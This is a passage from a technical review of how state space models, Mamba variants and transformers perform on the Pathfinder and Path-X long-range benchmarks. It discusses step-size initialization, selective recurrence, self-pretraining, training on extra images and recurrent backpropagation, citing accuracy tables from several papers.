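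The same paper shows the effect in a simpler task without images, where a single state space model had to reproduce a random input signal 1,000 steps later. The ideal kernel is zero everywhere except for a spike at distance 1,000. With evenly spaced frequencies and no decay, the kernel repeats every 2/Δ steps, so a period of 1,000 steps requires Δ = 0.002. The model learned the delay at this value but not at 0.003, where the kernel repeats every 667 steps and can't have a single spike at 1,000.

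The delay task explains why Δ can be too large, but on Path-X the original values were too small. A small Δ still allows a peak at 128, because a kernel that repeats every 200 steps can have one there if training finds the right weights. The lowered range must therefore have made a solution harder to find but not impossible.

A lack of fine detail may also have contributed. With a state of 64 numbers and Δ = 0.0001, the fastest wave in S4D-Lin takes at least 312 steps per cycle, which is more than two rows of the image, so its longest-lasting kernels can't distinguish pixels within the same row. The fastest wave in S4D-Inv takes only about 48 steps at the same Δ, which could be why S4D-Inv learned Path-X with the original range.

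Raising the upper limit to 0.1 added kernels that match the row width, but also kernels with a much shorter memory and finer detail. Padding each row with blank pixels to a width of 200 could separate these effects. If matching the row width is what matters, the original limit of 0.01 should then be just high enough.

The paper proposes S4D-DFouT, which sets decay and frequency separately. It spreads the starting frequencies evenly over the whole available range, so some are close to the row frequency whatever the image width. It scored 94.17% on Path-X, slightly below the adjusted S4D-Lin. The new model still involves some tuning, since its range of decay rates extends ten times lower for Path-X than for the shorter tasks.

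S4D-DFouT had its clearest success on Path-256, which has sequences of 65,536 pixels. Trained from scratch, it reached 87.89%, compared with the 67.82% that Amos and colleagues had measured for S4. Pretraining had already raised S4 to about the same level as S4D-DFouT, so better starting values and pretraining seem to solve the same problem.

### WaveSSM and the models that still fail

A state space recurrence does not guarantee success on Path-X. Mamba scores low, and the WaveSSM models of Solozabal and colleagues perform at chance.

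WaveSSM uses the S4 architecture but replaces the HiPPO polynomials with wavelets, which are waves that are close to zero outside a limited stretch of time. Each number in WaveSSM's state mostly represents one part of the past, rather than combining information from all of it as in S4, so the model can store separate events without mixing them up.

Solozabal and colleagues tested this with a signal of 4,000 steps in which markers picked out between 2 and 20 short segments. The model had to remember the segments and add them together at the end. The rest of the signal was filler, as in the adding problem. WaveSSM's error was about a tenth of S4's on this task, but S4 does better than WaveSSM on Path-X.

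The explanation that Solozabal and colleagues offer is a trade-off. The focus on short stretches of time that helps WaveSSM with brief events may hurt it when a task depends on very long distances. This fits the Path-X result, but the scores on the smaller Pathfinder images are harder to explain this way. The team tried each wavelet with two kinds of memory, one covering the whole past and one covering a sliding window of fixed length:

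| Wavelet | Whole past | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| Morlet | 94.94 | 73.31 |
| Gaussian derivative | Chance | 94.33 |
| Mexican hat | Chance | 73.42 |
| Slepian | Chance | 62.51 |

The Morlet wavelet works best with the whole past, while the Gaussian derivative works only with the sliding window. These results are less consistent than one would expect if a focus on short stretches were the main problem. They look more like the results of a model that is very sensitive to its starting values, as S4D-Lin was. S4D-Lin stayed at chance on Path-X for three years until a wider range of Δ solved the problem, so WaveSSM's failure may also depend on its settings.

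## Why Mamba scores low on Path-X

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is the best-known successor to S4. It is a selective model that does much better than S4 on language but much worse on Path-X. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (Yu and Erichson, 2025) lists Mamba at 69.26% on Pathfinder and 67.32% on Path-X, compared with 94.20% and 96.35% for S4.

Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger first reported these Mamba scores in *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024). They trained their own implementation because nobody had yet published Long Range Arena results for Mamba. Yu and Erichson's table contains the same six scores, and *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) repeats five of them, rounded. The three papers therefore seem to provide only one measurement of Mamba.

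### A recurrence that depends on the input

S4 uses the same Δ, *B* and *C* at every step, while Mamba recalculates them from the input. If *u*ₖ is the list of all features at position *k*, the formulas are

Δₖ = softplus(*w* · *u*ₖ + *b*)

*B*ₖ = *Bu*ₖ

*C*ₖ = *u*ₖᵀ*C*

The softplus function, log(1 + *e*ᶻ), keeps Δ positive. It is close to *z* when *z* is large and close to zero when *z* is very negative.

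Each feature forms one channel of the model and has its own state. As in S4, a larger Δ makes the state fade faster. It also lets in more of the new input, so a large Δ replaces the old contents, while a very small Δ leaves the state almost unchanged. In a text, this lets the model keep a name in memory while it skips filler words.

All channels share *w*, *B* and *C*, and only *b* differs between them. In S4D, every channel has its own *B* and *C*.

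Amo Alonso and colleagues point out that Mamba's formulas don't include a fixed recurrence like S4's as a special case. For example, Mamba's *B*ₖ and *C*ₖ are proportional to the input, so no choice of parameters makes them constant. Mamba therefore won't necessarily do as well as S4, even though its changing recurrence looks more general.

### Channels that duplicate each other

Yu and Erichson argue that sharing parameters makes Mamba's effective width smaller than its number of channels. They prove that a single S4D layer with enough channels can approximate any continuous function of its inputs, but that a single layer of Mamba's recurrence can't, however many channels it has. The proof assumes that Δ is constant and that the answer is read from the last position.

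Suppose each input is a single number, which the model multiplies by a different weight for each channel. In Mamba, this number enters the state both directly and through *B*ₖ, so the state is a sum of squares. Every channel has the same sum, κ₁*u*₁² + κ₂*u*₂² + …, multiplied by its own weight. If κ₁ and κ₂ are equal, the model can't distinguish the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), because the squares add up to 1 in both cases. In S4D, each channel can weight the past differently, so 128 channels can provide 128 different sums.

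Yu and Erichson illustrated this by training single-layer models to work out the strength of each wave in signals made of ten cosine waves. Adding channels made S4D more accurate but hardly helped Mamba, even though training could adjust Δ in both models.

A full Mamba network has several layers and a changing Δ, so the theorem doesn't mean that it can't solve Path-X. Tests on the Long Range Arena's Image task, which uses flattened greyscale photographs, are a better guide to the practical effect of sharing *B* and *C*. When Yu and Erichson made all the channels of S4D share them, accuracy fell from about 88% to below 80%. Mamba's reported score is 69.82%, so sharing could explain roughly half of the gap between Mamba and S4D.

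### Forgetting after a large input

An input-dependent Δ can also erase information that the model still needs. To study this, Yu and Erichson measured how much the final output reacts to a small change in each input, as a share of its reaction to all the inputs together. In S4D, these shares are the same for every sequence. In Mamba, they depend on the input, and a second theorem describes what happens when one input becomes very large:

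- If *w* · *u* is positive for that input, Δ becomes large and the state loses nearly everything it held. The shares of all earlier inputs shrink exponentially.
- If *w* · *u* is negative, Δ approaches zero and the large input barely enters the state. Its own share shrinks exponentially.

The accompanying experiment used sequences that were zero except at the first and last positions. The model had to output the size of the first input, and the last input was random noise. S4D did well throughout, but Mamba failed when the first input was small and the noise was large.

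Pixel values have a limited range, and most implementations of Mamba also normalise their inputs, as Yu and Erichson acknowledge. The extreme case is therefore unlikely on Path-X, but a milder version could still do harm. In the first layer, Δ can depend only on the local pattern of black and white pixels. Suppose a state loses 0.01% of its value at each black pixel and 5% at each white one. Over a row of 128 pixels, it keeps about 99% of its value if all of them are black, but only about 35% if 20 are white.

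The link between a pixel and the one above it would then depend on how many paddles lie between them in the sequence, which is unrelated to whether the two pixels belong to the same path. S4 avoids this problem because its kernels are fixed.

### Gradients that grow with length

Yu and Erichson also report that Mamba is unstable to train on the Long Range Arena. A single update occasionally reduces an accurate model to chance performance. They attribute this to the gradient for Δ's parameters, which measures how strongly the output changes with them.

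In S4D, this gradient is a sum of terms proportional to the inputs. If positive and negative terms partly cancel, the sum over *L* steps grows roughly like √*L*. Mamba's terms contain squared inputs, which can't cancel this way, so the sum grows like *L*. Mamba's gradient can therefore grow faster than S4D's by a factor of √*L*. Path-X sequences are 16 times as long as those of the small Pathfinder images, which would make the ratio of Mamba's gradient to S4D's four times as large.

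Calculations with randomly chosen systems matched the predicted growth. Yu and Erichson then trained S4D and Mamba to output a fixed weighted sum of their inputs. S4D's error fell smoothly, while Mamba's repeatedly rose and fell. Freezing the parameters that determine Δ made Mamba's training much steadier.

The proof sets *w* to zero, which makes Δ the same at every step, so the extra growth must come from the way *B*ₖ depends on the input. How much a changing Δ adds to the instability is an open question.

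### B2S6 and the role of complex numbers

To fix these problems, Yu and Erichson designed B2S6, short for Block-Biased-S6, where S6 is the name of Mamba's recurrence. It differs from Mamba in four ways:

- It divides the features into blocks, each with its own *w*, *B* and *C*. Mamba-2, the 2024 successor to Mamba, had already introduced such blocks.
- It adds a constant to *B*ₖ that differs between channels, so *B*ₖ no longer depends entirely on the input.
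- It uses complex numbers in *A* and *B*, which allow the state to oscillate as in S4.
- On the Long Range Arena, it uses a lower learning rate for the parameters behind Δ.

With either the blocks or the constant alone, a single layer can approximate any continuous function. The blocks also limit forgetting, because a large input can erase the state in one block and leave it intact in another. With eight blocks and random values of *w*, the chance that every block reacts in the same direction is 1 in 128.

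B2S6 scored 95.93% on Pathfinder and 97.90% on Path-X, averaged over five random starts. Both scores are higher than S4's, but S5 scored slightly higher on Path-X, at 98.58%.

Yu and Erichson tested the separate changes only on the Image task, with a smaller, four-layer network. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Version of B2S6 | One block | Eight blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Complex numbers, with the constant | 81.56 | 87.19 |
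| Complex numbers, without the constant | 71.77 | 81.54 |
| Real numbers, with the constant | 47.82 | 53.81 |

With eight blocks, removing the constant lowers the score by about 6 points, and so does merging the blocks into one. Replacing the complex numbers with real ones lowers the score by 33 points, although none of the three theorems is about complex numbers.

Mamba probably scores low because its state matrix uses real numbers, so the state can decay but not oscillate. According to Amo Alonso and colleagues, the matrix starts with the diagonal entries −1, −2, −3 and so on. The decay-only version of S4D starts with the same entries, and *Complex-Valued Phase-Coherent Transformer* notes that this version fails on Path-X, even though its recurrence is fixed. Part of Mamba's difficulty may therefore have nothing to do with selection.

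A weakness of the comparison is that the scores for Mamba and the real-valued B2S6 must come from quite different training conditions. Both models use real numbers, and B2S6 has two improvements that Mamba lacks, yet Mamba's reported 69.82% on Image is well above the 53.81% for B2S6. Running the same test on Path-X, with Mamba included, would show more clearly which changes matter there.

### Symbols and pixels

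Results from other selective models show which tasks are hardest for this kind of model. S7, by Taylan Soydan and colleagues, is a simplified selective model from 2024. PD-SSM, from *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, mixes the numbers in its state in a way that depends on the input. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X |
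|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 59.60 | 86.82 | 90.90 | 88.65 | 94.20 | 96.35 |
| Mamba | 38.02 | 82.98 | 72.14 | 69.82 | 69.26 | 67.32 |
| S7 | 63.77 | 87.22 | 91.80 | 61.14 | 65.62 | 61.50 |
| PD-SSM | 61.0 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 70.4 | 62.6 | Not tested |
| B2S6 | 63.85 | 88.32 | 91.44 | 88.81 | 95.93 | 97.90 |

S7 and PD-SSM do about as well as S4, or better, on the three tasks made of symbols or text, but they are 18 to 35 points behind it on the image tasks. Yu and Erichson's account fits this pattern. A few words often carry most of a sentence's meaning, so it makes sense for a model to use the content to decide what to keep. In ListOps, as *Naju* points out, a model also has to stop outdated partial results from interfering with the answer. By contrast, a model can tell almost nothing about whether a single white pixel will matter from the pixel alone, because its importance depends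 on where it is and what surrounds it.

Mamba's scores don't fit the pattern so well, because it is also far behind S4 on ListOps and Retrieval. S7 and PD-SSM are selective models that do well on both tasks, so some of Mamba's deficit probably comes from how Amo Alonso and colleagues trained it, or from details of its design.

### How much the training setup explains

Mamba-2 scored higher in a more recent comparison. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained four models with the same settings, each with about 50 million parameters, in *Elastic Spectral State Space Models for Train-Once Budgeted Inference*. Mamba-2 scored 81.03% on Pathfinder and 74.02% on Path-X, while STU, a state space model with fixed filters, scored 94.28% and 88.01%. The gap is smaller than in the 2024 results but still large.

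Mamba-2 was trained for only two passes through the Path-X data, however, compared with 120 for B2S6. Mamba-2 might have caught up with more training, or it might learn more slowly.

The direction in which a model processes the image also explains some of the difference, but not most of it. *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling* (2026) points out that S4 and similar models often process images in both directions. The paper's own selective network processes them only forwards and scored 84.92% on Pathfinder. But the first version of S4 also used only one direction, and it scored 88.10% on Path-X, 21 points above Mamba.

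*Efficient Unstructured Pruning of Mamba State-Space Models for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025) reports a much higher Long Range Arena average for Mamba, 83.1%, but this result is hard to interpret. The paper also lists a plain transformer at 77.6%, more than 20 points above the transformer's 2020 average, so the test conditions were probably very different.

Amo Alonso and colleagues tried to improve Mamba's results by starting it with a longer memory. They moved the multipliers on the state closer to 1, which helps fixed models. Mamba then did considerably worse or learned nothing useful, and they could not explain why.

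Two other designs do well on Path-X by limiting what the input can erase. Song and colleagues' own model, ES-SSM, has fixed filters, as STU does, but adds gates that scale each filter's output according to the input. The gates don't change how long each filter retains earlier inputs. ES-SSM scored 93.08% on Path-X, 5 points higher than STU, but Song and colleagues also trained it differently.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *HGRN2*, let the input control forgetting but set a limit on it. In each layer, the fraction of the state that survives a step is

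*f* = β + (1 − β)*g*

where the gate *g* depends on the input and β is a learned minimum. If β is 0.9999, at least 19% of the state's value survives all 16,384 steps of Path-X, whatever the pixels are. The minimum is zero in the first layer and rises in later layers, so the early layers can respond to local detail while the later ones keep a longer memory.

HGRN2 scored 98.12% on Path-X a year before B2S6, so a model with selective forgetting can reach high accuracy on this task. HGRN2's recurrence also uses real numbers, so complex numbers don't seem to be essential in every design, though they had a large effect in B2S6.

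### Rank on Path-X and rank on language

Researchers often measure language models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Lower is better. Qin and colleagues trained many architectures, each with about 45 million parameters, under the same settings on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table compares their perplexities with Path-X scores from the studies discussed above.

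| Model | Path-X accuracy in percent | Perplexity on Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|
| HGRN2 | 98.12 | 23.73 |
| S4 | 96.35 | 39.66 |
| LRU | 94.2 | 31.12 |
| DSS | 87.80 | 41.07 |
| Mamba | 67.32 | 23.19 |
| Transformer | Chance | 24.78 |

Mamba has the lowest perplexity and the transformer has the third lowest, but they score lowest on Path-X. S4 is second on Path-X and second to last on language modeling. HGRN2 does well on both, so a model doesn't have to give up one ability to gain the other.

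Yu and Erichson made a more controlled comparison by changing only the recurrence in the Mamba architecture. After one pass through a dataset of about 6 billion tokens, perplexity was 21.08 with Mamba's recurrence, 20.98 with B2S6 and 25.67 with S4D. The changes in B2S6 that solved Path-X therefore had no clear effect on language modelling. S4D's perplexity was 22% higher than Mamba's, even though S4D scored 91.95% on Path-X.

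These models had only about 250 million parameters, so the comparison can't show whether B2S6 would keep up with Mamba at a larger scale. Mamba-2 has been tested at 8 billion parameters. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compares it with a transformer of the same size after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Mamba-2 had the higher average accuracy on standard language tasks.

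However, perplexity and standard language tasks are weak tests of distant dependencies because nearby words are often enough to predict the next one, so a model could do well on them and still have trouble with long texts. *LongMamba* (2025), which introduces a method for extending Mamba's memory, leaves out two long-text retrieval tasks because a Mamba-based model scored close to zero on them with or without the method.

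Tests on long texts are therefore a fairer comparison, but their ranking of the models only partly matches the ranking on Path-X. On SCROLLS, a collection of tasks with long documents, Qin and colleagues found that HGRN2 improved more than Mamba as the models grew, which they thought might be due to HGRN2's larger state. But a 7-billion-parameter HGRN2 was weaker than LLaMA, a transformer. Yet Song and colleagues' transformer, trained from scratch on Path-X in 2026, failed the task, as the transformers of 2020 had.

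## Pretraining, augmentation and other changes to training

Transformers can learn Path-X after pretraining on the task's own images. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos and colleagues trained a transformer to fill in missing pixels in those images, then trained it on the labels as usual. This extra stage raised the accuracy of a model the size of the 2020 transformer from chance to about 88%.

Ordinary tuning raises scores much less. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Tri Dao and colleagues reran the plain transformer with better settings, and its Pathfinder score rose only from 71.40% to 72.7%.

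### How self-pretraining works

Amos and colleagues call their method self-pretraining because it uses no data from outside the task. For a Pathfinder image of 32 by 32 pixels, the steps are:

1. Hide a random half of the pixels, which is 512 out of 1,024.
2. Give the model the remaining pixels and train it to predict the hidden ones. The yes-or-no label plays no part in this stage.
3. After up to 200 passes through the training images, replace the layer that outputs pixels with one that outputs yes or no. Keep all the other weights.
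4. Train the whole model on the labels.

One version of the training hid 15% of the characters in the text tasks and 10% of the symbols in ListOps. In another version, the model predicted each element from the ones before it. The two versions scored almost the same on Pathfinder and Path-X.

Pretraining uses the same images as training from scratch but gives the model far more to predict. One pass through the 160,000 training images provides about 82 million hidden pixels, compared with 160,000 labels. Most of the hidden pixels are black background and easy to predict, but to fill in a half-hidden paddle, the model has to use pixels in the rows above and below, which are 32 or more positions away in the sequence. It can therefore learn the layout of the image before it is trained to trace paths, and S4's kernels do have peaks at the row width by the end of pretraining.

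The table shows accuracy in percent, with pretraining on hidden pixels. The from-scratch scores for the original-size transformer, and for S4 on Pathfinder and Path-X, come from earlier papers.

| Model | Training | Pathfinder | Path-X | Path-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | From scratch | 71.40 | Chance | Not reported |
| Transformer, original size | Self-pretraining | 88.45 | 87.73 | Not reported |
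| Larger transformer | From scratch | 76.64 | 84.72 | Too costly |
| Larger transformer | Self-pretraining | 94.16 | 92.98 | Too costly |
| S4 | From scratch | 94.20 | 96.35 | 67.82 |
| S4 | Self-pretraining | 94.92 | 96.94 | 87.11 |

The score of 71.40% comes from a different setup. *Long Range Arena* gives a learning rate of 0.01 for Pathfinder, at least ten times the rate Amos and colleagues used when training on the labels, so part of the improvement could have come from better settings. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* rules this out by using the same code and settings for both kinds of training. Over five random starts, the transformer averaged 67.2% from scratch and 85.0% with self-pretraining.

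### A transformer that learned Path-X from scratch

The larger transformer scored 84.72% on Path-X without pretraining. Other changes account for the first 35 points of its improvement, and pretraining adds only the last 8. A 2025 summary by Amos and colleagues repeats the 84.72% figure, so it is unlikely to be a misprint.

The model is not much larger than the original, with five layers instead of four and wider layers for processing each position separately. By a rough count, this raises the number of weights from 0.4 million to 1 million.

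It also uses a different position encoding. The original adds a position code to each pixel, while the larger model uses rotary encoding, which rotates the two lists of numbers that determine an attention score. If position *i* compares its query *q* with the key *k* of position *j*, and *R*ᵢ is a rotation by an angle proportional to *i*, the score depends on

(*R*ᵢ*q*) · (*R*ⱼ*k*) = *q* · (*R*ⱼ₋ᵢ*k*)

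Only the difference *j* − *i* remains. On Path-X, the pixel directly above is always 128 positions back, so a model that learns to attend to it at one position can do the same at nearly all others.

Amos and colleagues also restricted attention, which covered the whole image in the 2020 transformer. To save computation, they divided sequences of 16,384 pixels into four blocks of 4,096, each covering 32 rows. A pixel could attend only to its own block and the neighbouring ones, so information from the top block needed three layers to reach the bottom one. This restriction favours nearby pixels, which may have helped. But it can't be enough by itself, because the original-size transformer, apparently using the same blocks, stayed at chance when trained from scratch.

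Trained from scratch, the larger transformer did better on Path-X than on the small Pathfinder images, where it scored 76.64%, so longer sequences are not always harder for a transformer to learn from. The tasks also differ in other ways, since the small images are less clear and Amos and colleagues let transformers train on Path-X for up to five days on four GPUs.

### Pretraining in place of special starting values

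Self-pretraining hardly changed S4's results on Pathfinder and Path-X, which S4 had already learned from the labels alone. On Path-256, it added 19 points. Better starting frequencies later produced about the same gain without pretraining.

Amos and colleagues also tested whether pretraining could replace S4's careful design. They used a plain diagonal recurrence called DLR, which has no step size, no HiPPO matrix and no extra normalisation:

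*x*ₙ = Λ*x*ₙ₋₁ + **1***u*ₙ

*y*ₙ = *Cx*ₙ

Here Λ is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers and **1** is a list of ones, so the model adds each input directly to every number in the state. The table shows the accuracy on Path-X, in percent, of S4 and DLR when trained with the starting values that their designers recommend and when trained with small random values.

| Model | Starting values | From scratch | Self-pretraining |
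|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | Recommended | 96.35 | 96.94 |
| S4 | Random | 73.57 | 91.05 |
| DLR | Recommended | 92.33 | 96.38 |
| DLR | Random | 50.04 | 94.59 |

The last row gives the clearest evidence that training can substitute for design. With random starting values, DLR learned nothing from the labels alone, but after self-pretraining it came within 2 points of S4 trained from scratch. The recommended starting values still added about 2 points for DLR and 6 for S4 after pretraining.

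Pretraining on unrelated data is much less useful. Amos and colleagues tested Pythia, a transformer language model with 70 million parameters, on Pathfinder. It scored 80.05% when starting from weights learned from text and 74.31% when starting from random weights. They didn't test it on Path-X because of the compute required.

### Whether extra training time explains the gains

Self-pretraining adds a long stage of training, so the gains could come from more computation. To check this, Amos and colleagues fixed the total number of passes through the data and divided them between the two stages. On Image, the transformer scored 75.04% when all 150 passes used the labels, and 84.45% when the first 30 were used for pretraining. On Text, with 30 passes in total, using six for pretraining raised the transformer's score from 79.08% to 90.20%. S4 gained about 2 points on Text and nothing on Image.

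This control doesn't cover Pathfinder, where pretraining works much more slowly. In the replication by *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, ten passes of pretraining were enough for nearly the full gain on Image. On Pathfinder, accuracy rose like this:

| Passes of pretraining | Pathfinder accuracy in percent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67 |
| 1 | 69 |
| 10 | 71 |
| 50 | 71 |
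| 100 | 73 |
| 150 | 77 |
| 200 | 85 |

Nearly half of the gain came from the last 50 passes. With a fixed budget of 100 or 150 passes, the benefit on Pathfinder would probably be small. Longer training on the labels doesn't seem to work either. The 2020 transformer scored 71.40% after 200 passes, and a rotary transformer that Miralles-González and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes scored 67.09%.

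For Path-X, Amos and colleagues give only a rough comparison. After two days of training on the labels with four processors, a transformer classified at most 52% of its training images correctly. With one day of pretraining and one day on the labels, it reached at least 78%. The 52% figure presumably comes from the original-size model, since the larger model learned the task from scratch.

They also trained S4 on random subsets of Image and Text, down to 0.5% of the examples, and pretrained it only on the same subset. The relative benefit of pretraining grew to as much as 30% as the subsets shrank. Whether Pathfinder follows the same pattern is an open question. A model with fewer labels would probably depend more on pretraining, but a small set of Pathfinder images also gives it fewer examples of paddles to fill in.

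### What transformers fail to learn from labels

Amos and colleagues think pretraining mostly improves accuracy on new images, because most of their from-scratch models already fit the training data. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* puts more emphasis on a difficulty in training itself. Both problems appear on Pathfinder, where the four-layer transformer trained from scratch got 83% of the training images right but only 67% of new ones, so it had memorised many of its answers. With self-pretraining, it got 97% and 85%.

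Without pretraining, adding layers didn't help. Models with one, two and four layers all scored 67% on new images. With pretraining, they scored 70%, 78% and 85%. This makes sense if each layer can link pieces of a path that earlier layers have put together, but only after the model has learned to link pieces at all.

Pretraining on photographs instead of Pathfinder images raised training accuracy to 91% but left accuracy on new images at 68%. The photographs made it easier for the transformer to memorise answers but hardly helped it to trace paths. To do well on Pathfinder, the model therefore has to learn something from the Pathfinder images themselves, beyond starting with weights that are easier to train.

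*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* locates this knowledge by copying only some of the pretrained weights into a new model, initializing the rest randomly, and then training the model on the labels.

| Pretrained weights in the new model | Pathfinder accuracy in percent |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2 |
| Feedforward, normalisation and input layers | 66.9 |
| Attention only | 68.6 |
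| Attention, normalisation and input layers | 78.1 |
| All | 85.0 |

The feedforward layers process each position separately, and copying them had no effect. Copying attention alone had little effect, probably because attention in a deep network depends on the input it gets from the other layers. In a single-layer model, copying only the query and key weights, which determine how much positions attend to one another, gave the whole benefit, but this was just 3 points.

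After pretraining, these weights make each position attend mostly to positions close to it in the sequence. A short calculation shows why a model may have trouble learning this from labels. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, and let *L* be the sequence length. The output at position *i* is *o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. To classify the image, the model averages the outputs:

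(1/*L*) Σᵢ *o*ᵢ = Σⱼ [(1/*L*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ] *x*ⱼ

The average depends only on how much attention each pixel receives in total. At the start of training, attention is spread almost evenly. If every position shifts a little attention toward its neighbours, each pixel gains from nearby positions what it loses from distant ones. Apart from small effects at the ends of the sequence, the average stays the same, so the label provides no gradient toward local attention.

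The reconstruction error compares each output with the pixel at the same position, so it does react to this shift. If Δᵢⱼ describes the shift, adjusted so that each row sums to zero, and *C*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly pixels *i* and *j* vary together, the gradient is

−(1/*L*²) Σᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ

Neighbouring pixels tend to be white together, so moving attention toward neighbours reduces the error from the first step.

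The proof covers only the very start of training, and only a single attention layer with no nonlinearity between attention and averaging. A full transformer trained from scratch must get some useful signal from the labels about where to attend, because freezing attention at its random starting values lowered Pathfinder accuracy from 67% to exactly chance.

If the model lacks a preference for neighbouring positions, building one in should help. ALiBi, a position method, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two positions. FIRE learns how the score should change with distance. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* compares these methods using one run each, and the table shows accuracy on Pathfinder in percent.

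| Position information | From scratch | Self-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Added position codes | 67.1 | 85.1 |
| Rotary | 67.9 | 71.0 |
| ALiBi | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| FIRE | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Added codes and ALiBi | 67.8 | 90.1 |
| Added codes and FIRE | 67.4 | 71.4 |
| Rotary and ALiBi | 66.1 | 78.2 |

None of the methods solved the task when trained from scratch. ALiBi's preference for nearby positions also suits flattened images poorly, because the pixel directly above is 32 positions away and ALiBi ranks it below all the pixels in between. However, ALiBi gave the best result when combined with added codes and pretraining.

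The rotary result is hard to reconcile with the larger rotary transformer's 94.16%. The larger model has six layers on Pathfinder instead of four, but two extra layers alone don't seem enough to explain a 23-point difference. Each method was run only once, so a failed run could also explain it.

### More training images instead of pretraining

Miralles-González and colleagues reached similar scores without a separate pretraining stage. They suspected that transformers overfit because the tasks provide too little data for such a flexible model, so they enriched the data or the training objective for each task. For Image, they randomly altered the photographs. For ListOps, they shuffled the numbers in each operation, which doesn't change the answer. For the text tasks, they trained the model to predict both the labels and missing characters, adding the two errors.

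For Pathfinder, the improvement came from extra images rather than augmentation. The Long Range Arena includes easy, intermediate and hard sets, and researchers normally train only on the hard one. Miralles-González and colleagues trained on all three and tested only on hard images. They cut training from 200 passes through the data to 67, which kept the number of training steps about the same while tripling the number of different labeled images used for training.

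With this change, a six-layer rotary transformer scored 96.28%, about 2 points more than the self-pretrained transformer of Amos and colleagues. The same model scored 67.09% when trained only on the hard set. Miralles-González and colleagues think the easier images let the model find the relevant pattern sooner. Their experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of having more images, but training on three times as many hard images would.

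They found that the transformer needed to see the hard images several times to learn from them, but overfitted without additional data, so a limited number of variations worked best. For augmentation on Pathfinder, they recommend reflections and quarter turns, which don't blur the small images.

Position encoding mattered less than the additional images. With all three sets, transformers scored:

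- 90.48% with learned position codes
- 92.81% with fixed codes made of sine waves
- 96.28% with rotary encoding

Rotary encoding roughly halved the errors compared with fixed codes, but it was not enough on its own. Without the extra images, the model scored 67.09%.

The same group tested whether a convolution needs the restrictions that make S4 work. They used gMLP, a network with a sequence-long kernel whose weights can all change independently. No recurrence generates the kernel, and it doesn't have to fade with distance. With the extra images, gMLP scored 97.26% on Pathfinder, compared with 93.61% for S4 and 95.60% for S5 under the same training. The extra images made little difference to S4 and S5, whose published scores were 94.20% and 95.33%.

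Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that the design of state space models makes these tasks easier to learn from limited data but doesn't make the models better at handling distant dependencies. On Pathfinder, the result supports the claim that a kernel doesn't need a built-in decay. It is weaker evidence that a kernel needs no restrictions, because each gMLP layer had only two independent kernels, shared by all its features, while S4 has a separate kernel for every feature.

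None of these experiments included Path-X, which required more compute than the group had. A free kernel needs 2,047 weights to cover 1,024 pixels in both directions and would need 32,767 to cover a Path-X image, so the restrictions should matter most on that task.

### Starting with smaller images

A model can also learn a smaller version of the task first. *FlashAttention* is mainly a faster way to compute ordinary attention. The standard method stores a score for every pair of positions, which on Path-X takes about half a gigabyte per image and attention module, at two bytes per score. FlashAttention computes the scores in small blocks and discards them as it goes, so its memory use grows linearly with sequence length.

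This made training on Path-X practical. Dao and colleagues first trained a transformer for 200 epochs on Pathfinder images of 64 by 64 pixels, then expanded its set of position embeddings to fit larger images and continued training on those. For Path-X, they copied each position embedding from the small image to a two-by-two square of pixels in the large one.

Copying the codes on a grid avoids the mismatch in row width that made earlier attempts to transfer a model from small images to Path-X fail. The copied codes identify which pixels in the new image correspond to which pixels in the old one. They also give the model information about the two-dimensional layout, which the original rules forbid.

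The transformer reached 61.4% on Path-X. About 4 of those points came from another 200 passes, after which the model began to overfit. A sparse version, which skips most pairs of positions, scored 56.0% on Path-X and 63.1% on Path-256. Path-256 has larger images, but according to Dao and colleagues its paths are shorter relative to the image, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model handles longer distances better.

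These were the first transformer results above chance, but a year later self-pretraining produced much higher ones without labels from a second task. Learning to fill in pixels in full-size images may work better because the model learns the actual row width and gaps between paddles, instead of adjusting from a smaller image.

### Training recurrent networks over more steps

The training method limits how far a recurrent vision model can trace a contour. Backpropagation through time stores the state at every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, Linsley and colleagues could fit only six steps of the hGRU into 12 gigabytes of memory.

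Recurrent backpropagation avoids this by running the network until its state stops changing. If *F* is the update, *X* the image and *w* the weights, the final state satisfies *H* = *F*(*X*, *H*, *w*). Differentiating both sides gives

d*H*/d*w* = (*I* − *J*)⁻¹ ∂*F*/∂*w*

where *J* measures how the updated state depends on the previous one. The formula uses only the final state, so the memory needed no longer depends on the number of steps. But it requires the network to settle down, and the ordinary hGRU doesn't. With this method and 20 steps, it scored 0.71 on 14-paddle paths, compared with 0.98 for six steps of backpropagation through time. These scores measure the overlap between the labelled pixels and the true path.

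Linsley and colleagues therefore added the stability penalty that also helped with paths longer than those in training. The penalty limits *J* so that different states become more alike with each update, which makes the network converge. The combined method, contractor recurrent backpropagation, scored 0.95 with about half the memory.

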